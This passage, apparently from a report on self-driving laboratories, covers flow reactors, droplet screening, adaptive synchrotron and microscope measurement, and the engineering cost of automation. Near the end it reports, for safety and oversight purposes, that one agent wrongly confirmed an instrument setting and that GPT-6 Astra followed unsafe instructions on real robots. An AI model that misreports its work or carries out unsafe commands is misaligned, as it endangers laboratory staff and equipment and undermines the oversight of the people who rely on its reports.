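Abolhasani's group removed the wait by changing the conditions gradually and measuring continuously. Each slice of liquid enters the tube with a slightly different mixture from the one before. Software tracks when each slice entered and what happened to it on the way, then works out which experiment under constant conditions would have given the same result. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports a reading every half second and at least 10 times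 as much data as the ordinary method in the same time.

A reading every half second gives 7,200 an hour, but neighbouring readings are taken under almost identical conditions. If the pumps take an hour to raise the amount of catalyst from 1% to 5%, it changes by less than a thousandth of a percentage point between readings. The method draws a detailed curve through the possible conditions, which gives more information than four points but much less than thousands of scattered ones. A claimed gain of about 10 is therefore more believable than one based on the raw number of readings.

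The group tested the method on cadmium selenide quantum dots, a well-studied material that a spectrometer can measure almost instantly. The method would lose most of its benefit with an analyser that needed several minutes per sample. It also requires the liquid to travel through the tube without much mixing between slices, because otherwise the software could not match each result to the conditions that produced it.

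The approach also works for some reactions of interest to drug makers. In *Automated Dynamic Flow Experimentation for Rapid Kinetic Fitting of Transition Metal Catalysis*, Wagner and colleagues continuously varied the conditions of three reactions with metal catalysts. They fitted equations for the rate of each reaction, in one case within 8 hours, rather than searching directly for the best conditions. They then calculated the best conditions from the equations and checked them in an ordinary steady flow. Chemists can use such equations to answer a new question, such as how to use less catalyst, without a new search.

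### A catalyst laboratory without flow

For its latest catalyst laboratory, Flex-Cat, Abolhasani's group chose small closed reactors that run side by side. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*, from June 2026, describes the laboratory's work on hydroformylation, which turns propylene gas into either of two aldehydes used to make plastics and solvents. The reaction takes place between a gas and a liquid under pressure, and its rhodium catalyst behaves differently depending on the ligand, a molecule attached to the metal.

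Flex-Cat ran 680 experiments with 16 ligands in 2-millilitre reactors, divided into three searches. Two were for the best way to make each aldehyde, and the third was for ligands that could switch between the two when the conditions changed. Some ligands could do this, and the best combinations made the catalyst more than 2.5 times as active. The researchers then confirmed the leading candidates in 20-millilitre reactors.

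Side-by-side reactors lack the continuous measurements of a flow system, but they let slow reactions overlap. In the RoboChem-Flex search for conditions to add an ethyl group, the best residence time was 84 minutes. At 84 minutes each, a tube that handles one sample at a time can finish only about 17 experiments a day, however quickly the software chooses them.

### Droplets as test tubes

Droplet screening takes millions of droplets through one or two steps, whereas AlphaFlow takes one droplet through many. A chip pinches a stream of water-based liquid into drops surrounded by oil, and each drop serves as a separate test tube. A droplet 25 micrometres wide holds about 8 picolitres, so 1 millilitre can supply over 100 million of them. Filling 100 million microplate wells with 5 microlitres each would take 500 litres.

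Biologists use this method to improve enzymes. They make cells that carry many versions of an enzyme's gene and put the cells into droplets with a chemical that glows when the enzyme acts on it. A laser lights up each droplet as it passes, and an electric field pulls the bright ones into a separate channel. The biologists then recover the genes from those droplets, alter them and repeat. As in flow-cell sequencing, no robot has to keep track of individual samples, because the gene inside each droplet identifies it.

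Cells enter the droplets at random, and most droplets are wasted. If there is one cell for every 10 droplets on average, about 90% of the droplets are empty, 9% contain one cell and 0.5% contain two or more, so 100 million droplets give about 9 million useful tests. Adding more cells would fill more droplets, but more of them would contain a mixture of good and bad enzymes. Even with this waste, a machine that processes 1,000 droplets a second would finish all 100 million in 28 hours, while a drug-screening line that tests a million compounds a day would need 100 days to test the same number of wells.

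The readout is the main restriction. A detector has perhaps a thousandth of a second to measure each droplet, so the result nearly always has to be a flash of light, which many useful reactions do not produce. Biologists often substitute a chemical whose reaction does. This again raises the problem of predictive validity, because they may evolve an enzyme that is excellent at processing the substitute but mediocre at the intended reaction.

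Microfluidic machines can also produce training data for AI models. *Autonomous Nanomedicine*, a 2026 review, describes a chip with eight parallel mixers that makes 1,000 to 1,200 different recipes an hour of lipid nanoparticles, fatty particles that can carry drugs or RNA into cells. So far, its developers have validated the chip on 96 recipes, which it could make in less than 6 minutes. Testing what the particles do in cells or animals takes far longer, so a model could soon have much more data on how to make them than on whether they work.

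### Solids, separations and scale

Solids are the most familiar problem in flow chemistry. Many reactions form crystals or salts, and a few particles can block a narrow tube. In RoboChem-Flex's enzyme experiments, protein came out of solution and partly clogged the tubing, even though the starting solutions were clear. Lab Manager's *How Self-Driving Labs Can Cut Automation Costs by 90 Percent* lists solids among the platform's current limitations, along with air-sensitive chemistry and extremely harsh conditions.

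One solution is to replace the tube with a row of small stirred tanks, as Nandiwale, Hart and colleagues (2022) did in *Continuous stirred-tank reactor cascade platform for self-optimization of reactions involving solids*. Stirring keeps the particles moving as liquid flows from each tank to the next. Timing is less exact than in a tube, because some of the liquid leaves a stirred tank almost at once and some stays much longer. Using more tanks reduces this variation but makes the system larger and more complicated.

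Multistep syntheses are also difficult to automate in flow because of the work needed between steps. A chemist working with flasks can filter the product, evaporate the solvent and start the next step in a different solvent. In a flow system, each of these operations needs its own module, and the flow must suit all of them. AlphaFlow's gas-driven separator handled over 50 consecutive steps, but it only has to separate two liquids that do not mix. *Controlled multistep synthesis in a three-phase droplet reactor* describes an earlier system that avoided separation by adding fresh reagents to moving droplets over five stages. This is enough for growing quantum dots, but not for a drug synthesis whose second step fails in the presence of leftovers from the first.

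A reaction that depends on the fast mixing or bright light in a flow reactor's narrow tube may do worse in a larger vessel. Similarly, GPT-5's protein recipes gave different yields in wells and tubes. AlphaFlow's recipe worked about as well in an ordinary flask, but Volk and colleagues warn that reactions limited by mixing probably would not.

Chemists can often make more product without a large vessel by running the same tube for longer or adding identical tubes. At the settings that Pilon and colleagues used for the trifluoromethyl reaction, their 3.95-millilitre reactor could in principle make roughly 45 grams of product a day, provided that the yield holds and nothing blocks the tube. That is thousands of times as much as a single run in the search produced, and plenty for most laboratory tests.

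## Synchrotrons and electron microscopes that choose their own measurements

In a flow reactor, software can start a new experiment by changing the speed of a pump. Synchrotron beamlines and scanning transmission electron microscopes need even less handling, because scientists already run them from a computer by moving motors and reading detectors. Software can choose where on a sample to measure next, instead of the scientists.

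### What the instruments measure and why time on them is scarce

The protein centres used beamlines to study crystals, but researchers use other beamlines to study films, metals and plastics. In small-angle X-ray scattering, a detector records X-rays that the sample deflects by a few degrees or less. The pattern shows how far apart nanometre-sized particles are, how well they line up and in which direction.

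A scanning transmission electron microscope sweeps a finely focused beam of electrons across a very thin sample to build an image. It can also stop at a point and measure how much energy the electrons lose there. The resulting spectrum depends on the material's chemistry and on how the material's electrons move.

There are only about 30 large synchrotrons in the world, according to *Generic Rolling Access to Synchrotron Radiation Facilities* (Dey, Bagschik and colleagues, 2025). Most call for research proposals two or three times a year and have outside experts rank them. The average wait from proposal to measurement is about nine months with two calls a year and six months with three. Successful teams get a few hours to a few weeks of beamtime.

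The controls are electronic partly for safety. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025) describes an X-ray beamline at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, where nobody may enter the experimental room while the beam is on. A scan there is a line of code that specifies two motors, their start and end positions, the number of steps and the exposure time, so closing the loop mostly requires software.

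One sample can also contain hundreds of experiments. Researchers can make a film whose composition or processing changes gradually from one edge to the other. The instrument can then test a new material by moving the film a millimetre, without a robot arm.

### How gpCAM chooses the next point

gpCAM, a program developed at Berkeley Lab, runs the same kind of loop as in the dye example, but at a beamline the candidates are positions on the sample instead of reaction conditions. Noack, Doerk and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Materials Discovery Driven by Gaussian Process Regression*, describe its surrogate model, a Gaussian process. After each measurement, analysis software reduces the X-ray pattern to a number, such as the size of the crystal grains, and estimates its error. gpCAM then refits its surface to all the results, and the motors move the sample to the point that the acquisition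 function scores highest.

The fit assumes that nearby points are similar. With a single, error-free measurement and one common choice of formula, the calculation is:

r = e^(−distance ÷ length scale)

prediction = average + r × (measured value − average)

uncertainty = s × √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the two points, and s is the typical spread of values across the sample. Suppose the grains average 20 nanometres, s is 8 nanometres, the length scale is 2 millimetres, and the first measurement gives 30 nanometres. One millimetre away, r is 0.61, so the prediction is 26.1 with an uncertainty of 6.4. Four millimetres away, the prediction is 21.4 with an uncertainty of 7.9, close to the 20 and 8 expected with no measurement. The program combines multiple measurements using the correlations between every pair of points.

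The program estimates the length scale from the data, separately for each direction if necessary. It also gives unreliable measurements less weight. If the error in the first measurement were 8 nanometres, the prediction one millimetre away would be 23.0 instead of 26.1, and the uncertainty would rise to 7.2. The program would then be more likely to measure in that area again.

The formula for uncertainty does not include the measured values, so a program that always chose the most uncertain point would spread its measurements fairly evenly, much like a grid. The larger savings come from acquisition functions that also use the predictions, for instance to look for high values or sudden changes.

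### Six measurements instead of 17

Suppose a strip of film is 16 millimetres long. The grains are 10 nanometres wide on the left and 30 on the right, and researchers want to find the boundary, which is at 10.6 millimetres. A grid scan with a point every millimetre takes 17 measurements.

An adaptive search could measure both ends and then look for places where uncertainty is large and the predicted value changes quickly. In this simple case, that is roughly the middle of the gap containing the boundary.

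| Measurement | Position | Grain size | Boundary lies between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0 and 16 mm | 10 and 30 nm | 0 and 16 mm |
| 3 | 8 mm | 10 nm | 8 and 16 mm |
| 4 | 12 mm | 30 nm | 8 and 12 mm |
| 5 | 10 mm | 10 nm | 10 and 12 mm |
| 6 | 11 mm | 30 nm | 10 and 11 mm |

Locating the boundary to within a quarter of a millimetre would take two more measurements, for a total of eight, whereas a grid would need 65.

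The grid is better at finding unexpected features. If the strip also had a band of large grains between 2 and 4 millimetres, the grid would detect it, but the six adaptive measurements would miss it. Researchers can reduce this risk by reserving some measurements for exploration, which also reduces the savings.

### Two X-ray scattering studies

Noack and colleagues tested the method at Brookhaven National Laboratory on a 50 by 60 millimetre film of polymer-coated gold nanorods. The coating speed varied in one direction across the film, and the surface treatment of the glass varied in the other. The program explored the film for the first four hours, and for the next 11 it also looked for places where the rods were well aligned. It made 1,520 measurements in all.

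Within a few hours, the program found a well-ordered band 10 millimetres wide, where the film was one layer thick. It also revealed an unexpected ordered region, which the researchers attribute to unstable flow near the middle of the coating blade.

They write that a grid scan could not have found such regions so quickly at this resolution. That is true of a grid as fine as the X-ray beam, which was 0.2 millimetres wide, because it would have needed 75,000 ten-second exposures, or almost nine days. But the program made only about 464 measurements in the first four hours. A grid with that many points would have had one every 2.5 millimetres, enough for about four rows within the band, and would probably have found the band about as fast. The program's advantage was that it could then concentrate on the interesting parts without anyone choosing a resolution in advance.

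In *Autonomous discovery of emergent morphologies in directed self-assembly of block copolymer blends*, Doerk, Stein and colleagues (2023) used gpCAM to study polymers that arrange themselves into tiny patterns on a template, and found new patterns. The experiment took about six hours, and the researchers estimate that traditional methods would have taken a month, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Autonomous methods can discover new materials, faster*. The six hours appear to exclude making the samples, which was done at the laboratory's fabrication facilities, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *AI Discovers New Nanostructures Using X-rays*.

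### CAMEO's search for a memory material

A phase-change memory stores data by switching a material between a crystalline and a disordered state. In *On-the-fly Closed-loop Autonomous Materials Discovery via Bayesian Active Learning*, Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for a mixture of germanium, antimony and tellurium whose two states absorb light as differently as possible. They made a wafer with 177 spots of different composition and took it to the Stanford synchrotron.

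The CAMEO program relied on the fact that a material's best properties often occur in a particular crystal structure or at the boundary between two. It first used X-ray diffraction to map which structure formed at which composition. When the map had mostly stopped changing, the program used it to search for the best composition.

CAMEO found the best spot on its 19th measurement, after about 10 hours. Measuring all 177 spots would have taken over 90 hours. Each spot takes about half an hour either way, so CAMEO saved time only by measuring fewer spots. Comparing it with a full scan overstates its advantage, because measuring the spots in random order would find the best one after 89 measurements on average, about five times as many as CAMEO needed. In simulations, CAMEO was on average at most about 20 measurements ahead of ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

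The new material, GST467, lies at a boundary between structures. Its two states differ by 0.76 electronvolts in the energy at which they start to absorb light, compared with 0.23 for GST225, a well-known alloy used in rewritable discs. The group also built a memory device from GST467 that lasted at least 30,000 switching cycles. This is stronger evidence of a useful discovery than the A-Lab had in 2023.

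The run was not fully autonomous. People measured the wafer's optical properties beforehand and gave CAMEO the raw data. In every cycle, an expert also had to process the optical data for the chosen spot, so someone had to be available for all 10 hours.

### An electron microscope and a fragile crystal

In *Physics discovery in nanoplasmonic systems via autonomous experiments* (2021), Roccapriore, Kalinin and Ziatdinov used an electron microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to study flakes of MnPS₃, a layered material that electron beams easily damage. They suspected that electrons at the edges of a flake would oscillate together in a way that nobody had reported for this material.

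gpCAM's usual method treats two points as similar if they are close together. The Oak Ridge program treats them as similar if their surroundings look alike. It first takes a quick image of the flake, and a neural network reduces the small patch around each point to a few numbers. A Gaussian process then uses those numbers in place of distances. If one edge gives an interesting spectrum, the program expects other edges to do the same.

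The image had 2,500 points. After spectra from two or three random points, the program looked for points where the signal expected at an edge was strong compared with the signal from the bulk of the material. After 10 to 25 spectra, or at most 1% of the points, it could predict where the edge signal occurred.

This saved very little time. Each spectrum took a tenth of a second, so measuring every point would have taken about four minutes. But it would also have exposed the flake to the spectroscopy beam 100 times as long as 25 spectra did, and the later spectra might have come from damaged material.

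The researchers' choice of target determined what the program found. When they set it to look for the strongest signal of any kind, it mostly measured the body of the flake instead of its edges.

Beam damage can also cause errors in an autonomous program's results. If the program keeps returning to an interesting spot, the beam may change the material there, and the change will enter its model as a property of the sample. Limiting the dose at each point would help, but somebody has to know what the limit should be.

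### Language models at the controls

gpCAM can choose points, but somebody still has to connect it to the motors and the analysis software and tell it what to look for. At the Brookhaven beamline, this used to take about six hours for a basic experiment, and such experiments typically needed three experts. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, gave much of this work to a team of language-model agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One agent ran the beamline, another analysed the data, and a third set up gpCAM. The agents did not replace the established programs for these tasks but wrote code to connect and configure them.

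One scientist used the agents to map films of semiconductor nanorods in three sessions totaling more than 50 hours. Setup took about two hours, and the researchers estimate that setting up a basic experiment would now take one. The scientist also requested 23 changes during the experiment, such as a new goal or search area, which took a median of 22 minutes to reach the first measurement. Previously, complex changes had to wait until the next visit, sometimes for months.

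The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text the team exchanged but contributed about a fifth of the ideas, and those ideas led to changes in the code more often than the agents' did. The scientist also caught mistakes by looking at the results. In one case, the program was supposed to move the sample in steps as small as 0.01 millimetres. An agent confirmed that the setting was correct, but the scientist noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. These results come from one scientist at one beamline, and a less experienced user might miss such errors.

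In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) asked an AI agent to test how the settings of certain magnets affect beam size in the accelerator that supplies the beamlines at Berkeley's Advanced Light Source. The agent cut the preparation from several hours to a few minutes, but the measurement still took about an hour. If the preparation used to take four hours, it became about a hundred times as fast, while the whole job became nearly five times as fast.

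Agents can also run microscopes. In *TEM Agent*, Wall, Pattison and colleagues (2025) had a commercial language model, with no extra training, carry out complicated procedures on an electron microscope. But *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) warns, based on tests with X-ray microscopes, that success on a set of test tasks may not carry over to new ones. In Vriza and colleagues' tests at Argonne, human feedback helped the models write correct commands but did little to improve how they read images. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

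A mistake with an accelerator affects many people at once. The Advanced Light Source's accelerator serves more than 40 beamlines, and an interruption of the beam typically lasts at least half an hour. The facility could therefore lose 20 hours of beamtime across its beamlines from one wrong magnet setting, or more if the setting damaged equipment. Hellert and colleagues require an operator to approve every command that changes a setting.

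Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend building safety limits into the control software instead of relying on the agent to follow them. They also recommend giving agents only a few high-level commands, such as one that takes an image at a given place, and rejecting new commands while an instrument is busy. These precautions make an agent less flexible, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff on a shared machine.

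### Data and the Genesis Mission

A program can choose the next measurement only after it has analysed the last one. Analysis is quick when software reduces a scattering pattern to a few numbers, but much harder in tomography, where a computer has to combine many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture. Upgrades are also increasing the flow of data. *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022) predicted that the Advanced Light Source would soon be unable to store and process its data locally.

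The US Energy Department is trying to solve this problem by linking its laboratories. Its Genesis Mission began in November 2025 and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The programme had 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

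One of them, SYNAPS-I, is building shared AI models to analyse images from seven X-ray and neutron facilities (Berkeley Lab, 2026). Its 17 tomography beamlines can use a common system to move data, start calculations on distant supercomputers and store models. Cindy Lee, writing for the Advanced Light Source, says work that used to take months now takes minutes. If that speed is typical, researchers could use the results to change an experiment while they still have the beam. But the comparison comes from the project itself, and much of the original delay may have been time before anyone looked at the data.

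### How much the saved hours shorten a study

CAMEO saved about 80 hours of measuring. If the team had waited six months (about 4,400 hours) for beamtime, that saving would have shortened the time from proposal to result by less than 2%. This estimate excludes the time spent making the wafer beforehand, and studying the new material and building the device afterwards, none of which CAMEO sped up.

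Changing how proposals are handled can save more time, without making any measurement faster. The DESY laboratory in Hamburg is testing year-round submission and review of proposals at five beamlines. Dey and colleagues put the average wait at about two months instead of nine.

Saving time matters more when it spares a team a second visit. A team with three days of beamtime could not finish a 90-hour scan and might have to apply again and wait another six to nine months. With a 10-hour search, it could finish on the first day and use the other two to check the result or study more wafers, if it had prepared them in advance. The facility could instead give the spare days to other teams, which would shorten the queue if the number of proposals stayed the same.

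## The engineering work of building and rebuilding an automated laboratory

A program such as gpCAM can control a synchrotron beamline with little new hardware, but most laboratories are less automated to begin with. Somebody has to connect instruments from different manufacturers, write software to control them, and adapt both whenever the procedure changes. The cost of this labour largely determines which experiments are worth automating.

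### Before the first experiment

In *Automation isn't automatic*, Christensen, Yunker and colleagues (2021) imagine a PhD student who wants to automate a search for good reaction conditions but can't afford a commercial system. The student collects pumps, stirrers and heaters, each with different control software. After many leaks, cabling problems and small programming errors, the system completes a run with water. When the student starts the chemistry, the pumps are inaccurate with organic solvents, a stock solution decays, and a valve reacts with a starting material. By the 20th round the parts are out of sync, and the student has to rebuild everything.

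A richer laboratory has to do much the same work. Each instrument needs a driver, a program that translates the laboratory's commands into ones the instrument accepts. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the A-Lab's control software runs 28 devices of 16 types through hand-written adapters. Some instruments have no proper interface for outside software. Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues, who were building a self-driving laboratory in Toronto, warn in *Autonomous Chemical Experiments* (2022) that workarounds for such instruments add new ways to fail. They also had to write control software for the two main systems they had bought ready-made.

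A scheduler then has to assign each step to a machine and a time, taking into account which steps can wait. Engineers teach the robot arm its positions and make holders that keep each container in exactly the right place. One Toronto laboratory, which Bai and colleagues used for the work described below, needed custom plate holders at five places, including the liquid handler, shaker and sealer.

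Error recovery is difficult because the software first has to notice the error. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without reporting it. Holland and Davies (2020) point out in *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* that an unnoticed dosing error can spread to thousands of samples. The software also has to convert each instrument's files into a common format and attach every result to the right sample.

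Finally, the laboratory has to check that the automated procedure gives correct results. This work may have to be repeated for each new material. Seifrid and colleagues say that accurately dispensing less than about 20 milligrams of a solid is difficult for machines, and that hundreds of solids may each need their own settings. They did not always consider this feasible when searching for new molecules.

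### What integration costs

Christensen and colleagues complain that developers often leave these problems out of their papers or mention them only in supplementary files. Published costs are therefore scarce, especially for labour, and the available figures cover different kinds of work.

Holland and Davies estimate that a bespoke automated system for a biology laboratory costs £100,000 to £1 million. Carnegie Mellon asks sponsors for $100,000 to integrate one new piece of equipment into its cloud laboratory. Developing a new drug test for Eve, a robot that already worked, took about one person-month and $15,000. These figures suggest that adapting a working laboratory can cost far less than building one, but the saving depends on how similar the new procedure is to the old ones.

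### The break-even rule

Suppose that a laboratory spends F on integration, and that each sample then costs *a* with the machine instead of *m* by hand. For N samples, manual work costs m × N and automation costs F + a × N. Automation is cheaper once:

N > F ÷ (m − a)

If integration costs $150,000, each manual sample costs $30 and each automated sample costs $5, the laboratory breaks even at 6,000 samples. The table shows how the break-even point changes with each of these costs. All the figures are illustrative.

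| Case | F | m | a | Samples to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | $150,000 | $30 | $5 | 6,000 |
| Cheaper manual work | $150,000 | $15 | $5 | 15,000 |
| A machine that needs constant supervision | $150,000 | $30 | $20 | 15,000 |
| A machine that costs nothing to run | $150,000 | $30 | $0 | 5,000 |
| Cheaper integration | $15,000 | $30 | $5 | 600 |

Eliminating the machine's running costs would lower the threshold only from 6,000 to 5,000, whereas cutting the integration cost by 90% would lower the threshold by the same proportion. Cheap manual labour raises the threshold, which may be one reason university laboratories, with their many students, automate less than companies do.

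The rule assumes that the procedure stays the same. If each change costs $10,000 in new engineering and the machine saves $25 a sample, the laboratory has to run at least 400 samples between changes to pay for them. Procedures in exploratory research often change sooner than that. Holland and Davies list variable protocols and short-term funding among the causes of what they call the "automation gap" in academic biology.

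The number of samples is also only a forecast. *The role of the automation development group in analytical research and development* describes how the drug company DuPont Merck installed a workstation for preparing tablet samples in 1992. Staff validated it and ran more than 500 preparations in three months. The company bought a second machine to handle the expected growth in work, then cancelled the drug project. At 500 preparations every three months, 6,000 would have taken three years.

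Cost per sample leaves out some good reasons to automate. *The expanding role of robotics in the clinical laboratory* describes two indices for judging a laboratory robot. One divides the value of the labour saved each year by the total installed cost, so a $150,000 robot that saves 1,000 hours a year at $50 an hour has an index of one third and pays for itself in three years. The other covers benefits such as precision, flexibility and faster results. A robot may also do work that people can't do at any reasonable price, such as Adam's closely timed growth measurements.

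### The long tail of laboratory work

The break-even rule explains why laboratories can automate a large share of their samples but only a small share of their procedures. An institute might use 100 procedures a year, running five of them on 10,000 samples each and the other 95 on 50 samples each. At the costs in the starting example, automating the five common procedures pays for itself within a year and covers 91% of all samples. Automating one of the others would save $1,250 a year, barely enough to pay for a few days of an engineer's time.

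The 95 rare procedures are the long tail. A biologist might need a certain plant tissue for one experiment, a modified microscope for the next, and a new way of extracting a protein after that. A machine could perhaps handle any of these, but the biologist would have finished before an engineer got it working. On this argument, automation will spread one task at a time, starting with the most repeated, and most of the tail will stay manual until machines can do skilled manual work in general. Automating the common procedures faster would mainly leave people with more of the rare ones to do.

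Groth and Cox (2017), in *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research*, searched 1,628 papers for methods that commercial robotic laboratories supported, and found at least one in 86% to 89% of the papers. This is compatible with a long tail of rare methods, because nearly every project uses some common procedures as well. The survey counts a paper with one supported method and nine unsupported ones the same as a paper whose methods are all supported, and it does not show how many samples each method involved.

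The tail is also not entirely fixed. If sixty laboratories that each need 100 samples all accept the same procedure, they could share one machine and run 6,000 samples between them, which is the economic case for cloud laboratories. Researchers can also change the question to suit a cheap machine, as biologists did when they turned measurements of gene activity into sequencing problems. Neither approach helps with an experiment that is unusual for good scientific reasons.

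### Standards and cheap hardware

One way to lower F is to adopt a shared driver standard, which reduces duplicate work. If ten control programs must each run 30 kinds of instrument, developers need 300 drivers without a standard. With one, they need 40, one for each program and one for each kind of instrument. A laboratory with a single control program saves no work unless manufacturers or other laboratories write some of the drivers.

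SiLA 2 is the most mature open standard of this kind, according to Zhu and colleagues. Control software can find an instrument that follows it on the network without manual configuration and read a list of the instrument's commands. But the standard has no way to reserve an instrument, state its safe physical limits or attach an uncertainty to a result. Zhu and colleagues have designed, but not built, a protocol that would add these features for AI agents. Other standards, such as AnIML and Allotrope, cover result files but not instrument control.

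At Brookhaven's synchrotron, 26 of the 28 beamlines use the same software to run experiments, and several other facilities have adopted it. Sharing is easier there because the beamlines' motors and detectors have a lot in common and one employer can choose a single system. A project spread over five sites in Canada, Britain, the United States and Japan made and tested more than 1,000 candidate molecules for lasers with control software that used SiLA 2, but it still needed custom work to connect the laboratories.

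Open software can help even without a formal standard. In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues list open-source tools including PyLabRobot, a Python library that can control liquid handlers from different manufacturers. They also suggest that laboratories test a procedure on a cheap copy of an expensive system before sending it to a central facility, which would keep the expensive machine free while people find the mistakes.

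Hardware has become cheaper too. Two engineering undergraduates in Toronto built an electrochemistry robot for under $500, using a 3D printer frame and aquarium pumps, according to the Acceleration Consortium (2025). Lab Manager reports that the developers of the $5,000 RoboChem-Flex have released its diagrams and code for others to copy.

A low price for parts can be misleading because labour does not get cheaper with them. If an engineer costs $10,000 a month and needs one month to get the $500 robot working, F is $10,500, and the laboratory breaks even at 420 samples instead of 20. Good instructions would shorten that work, so *Democratizing self-driving labs through user-developed automation infrastructure* calls for developers to document their hardware better. Modular systems such as Ginkgo's carts make instruments easier to rearrange, but a new procedure may still need new settings,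 holders and checks, and standard commands and connectors do not prevent solids from clogging tubes.

### AutoLabs and the cost of a new protocol

Language models could reduce this labour. AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a request in ordinary English into instructions for the Big Kahuna, a commercial liquid handler that can also heat and stir. In one test, a chemist asks for reactions between acetic acid and four alcohols, each stopped at six different times. The system has to calculate the amounts, arrange the vials and schedule the transfers.

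*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several agents based on OpenAI models that are now old. One clarifies the request, one calculates quantities, and others arrange the vials, plan the heating and stirring, and put the steps in order. Another then checks for mistakes. Rule-based code writes the final file for the machine, because the file's format is rigid and the researchers found that such code got it right every time.

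They compared 20 versions of the system on five experiments. Using a model trained for step-by-step reasoning cut errors in chemical amounts by over 85% on complex tasks. The best versions scored above 0.89 on difficult syntheses, on a scale where 1 means the procedure has every required step and no wrong ones. That is a good first draft. But a 40-step procedure that scores 0.9 would typically have about four wrong or missing steps, and one can be enough to ruin the experiment.

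*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the robot fully executed two of the five experiments. An expert's help improved the procedures, but the expert still missed some errors, including an unwanted delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the results were worse than when the system proceeded alone.

AutoLabs mainly makes it easier to change the protocol on a machine that already works. This matters for rare experiments, because many of them are new combinations of common steps. AutoLabs does not connect a new instrument or make a holder for an unfamiliar vial.

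### Self-Building Labs

Bai and colleagues gave an AI agent much more of the integration work. Their system, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, starts with a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and whatever control interfaces its instruments have, then tries to build what is missing.

The agent first makes a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory that it keeps up to date with readings from the real devices. It looks for existing 3D models of the instruments or builds rough ones from photographs and manuals. It then corrects their positions with the help of a camera on the robot's wrist. The simulated instruments accept the same commands as the real ones, so the agent can try a program in the twin before sending it to the laboratory.

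Simulation is accurate enough for carrying a plate across the room, but not for fitting it into a tight holder. For the tight fit, the agent experiments with the real arm and uses force sensors as well as cameras. If the plate touches something too early, for example, the arm stops, tries small sideways movements until the force drops, and continues down. Reasoning about each movement was too slow for a chemical procedure, so the agent saves successful sequences as scripts. These run without the language model and return control to it only when something unexpected happens.

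The most impressive example is loading a plate into an HPLC instrument, which separates and measures the chemicals in a liquid. Its sample drawer has a spring catch meant for human fingers, and the plate holder inside leaves gaps of only about 0.4 and 0.2 millimetres on each side of the plate. The researchers had fitted magnets so that the arm could pull the drawer, but the magnets let go before it was fully open. The agent worked out how to hook one gripper finger behind the front panel instead, and built a 32-action sequence that opens the drawer and loads the plate. An engineer might have needed several attempts to do the same.

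The main demonstration was a complete experiment on quantum dots made of cadmium sulphide:

1. People mixed the stock solutions, pipetted them into a source plate and told the agent what it contained.
2. The agent designed 48 mixtures, wrote the protocol and tested it in a simulator. A person approved the plan.
3. A liquid handler carried out 236 commands to make each mixture twice, filling 96 wells.
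4. A robot arm on a rail took the plate through 19 stages. It carried the plate to a sealer, put it down to change its grip and loaded it into a plate reader.
5. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured its light every hour.

The brightest wells were among the most alkaline. The experiment used one plate with a fixed design, so it tested whether the agent could put together a working procedure, not whether it could find better quantum dots. One success is also weak evidence of reliability. If each of the 19 stages works 99% of the time, the whole sequence fails on about one plate in six.

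In another test, a device for stirring and illuminating vials lacked a suitable holder. The agent designed and 3D-printed one, and a robot arm picked it up and pressed it into place. A second arm then delivered a vial, which the device stirred for a minute. The holder was simple, but waiting for someone to design, print and fit such parts is a typical delay in automation.

The agent also took over an existing RoboChem-Flex without its usual control software. In about 90 minutes, it built a digital twin and a model of the machine's 28 liquid channels. After calibration, it predicted liquid arrival times to within 1.4 seconds for trips that took 5 to 10 minutes, and it later carried out ten light-driven reactions. It had the platform's published documentation, and an operator had to help it find the right needle depth.

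Some of the more ambitious demonstrations took place only in simulation. These include a mobile robot carrying a rack of vials between workstations, a new layout for a glovebox, and a robot taking a sample to another floor by lift. In the real laboratory, people still supervised the development of new skills and supplied facts the sensors could not detect. They also had to step in when agents disagreed and kept repeating the same arguments.

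Safety takes further engineering. Bai and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra followed unsafe instructions on real robots, so their system limits speed and stops the arm on unexpected contact, regardless of the model's output. The digital twin can predict collisions, but it does not cover chemical hazards.

These results make it plausible that agents will greatly reduce integration labour, but Bai and colleagues did not measure how much labour the agents saved. The 90 minutes covers only one part of one project and excludes the time people spent adding cameras, supervising trials and building the agent system. The researchers say the next step is to measure whether reusing skills reduces the engineering effort and human help that new tasks need.

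### How to tell whether integration is getting cheaper

A fair test would start with perhaps ten procedures that a laboratory had never automated, chosen before anyone knew which would be easy. Engineers would integrate half of them in the usual way, and an agent with human help would integrate the rest. The researchers would record every hour of human work, including supervision and repairs, along with the cost of computing, sensors and parts. A procedure would count as finished only after it had processed, say, 100 consecutive samples with acceptable results and no unplanned help.

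If F is falling, the agent's procedures should cost much less to finish, and later ones should cost less than earlier ones as it reuses its skills. A second laboratory with different instruments should then get similar savings, since otherwise the gains might come from the agent's familiarity with the first laboratory.

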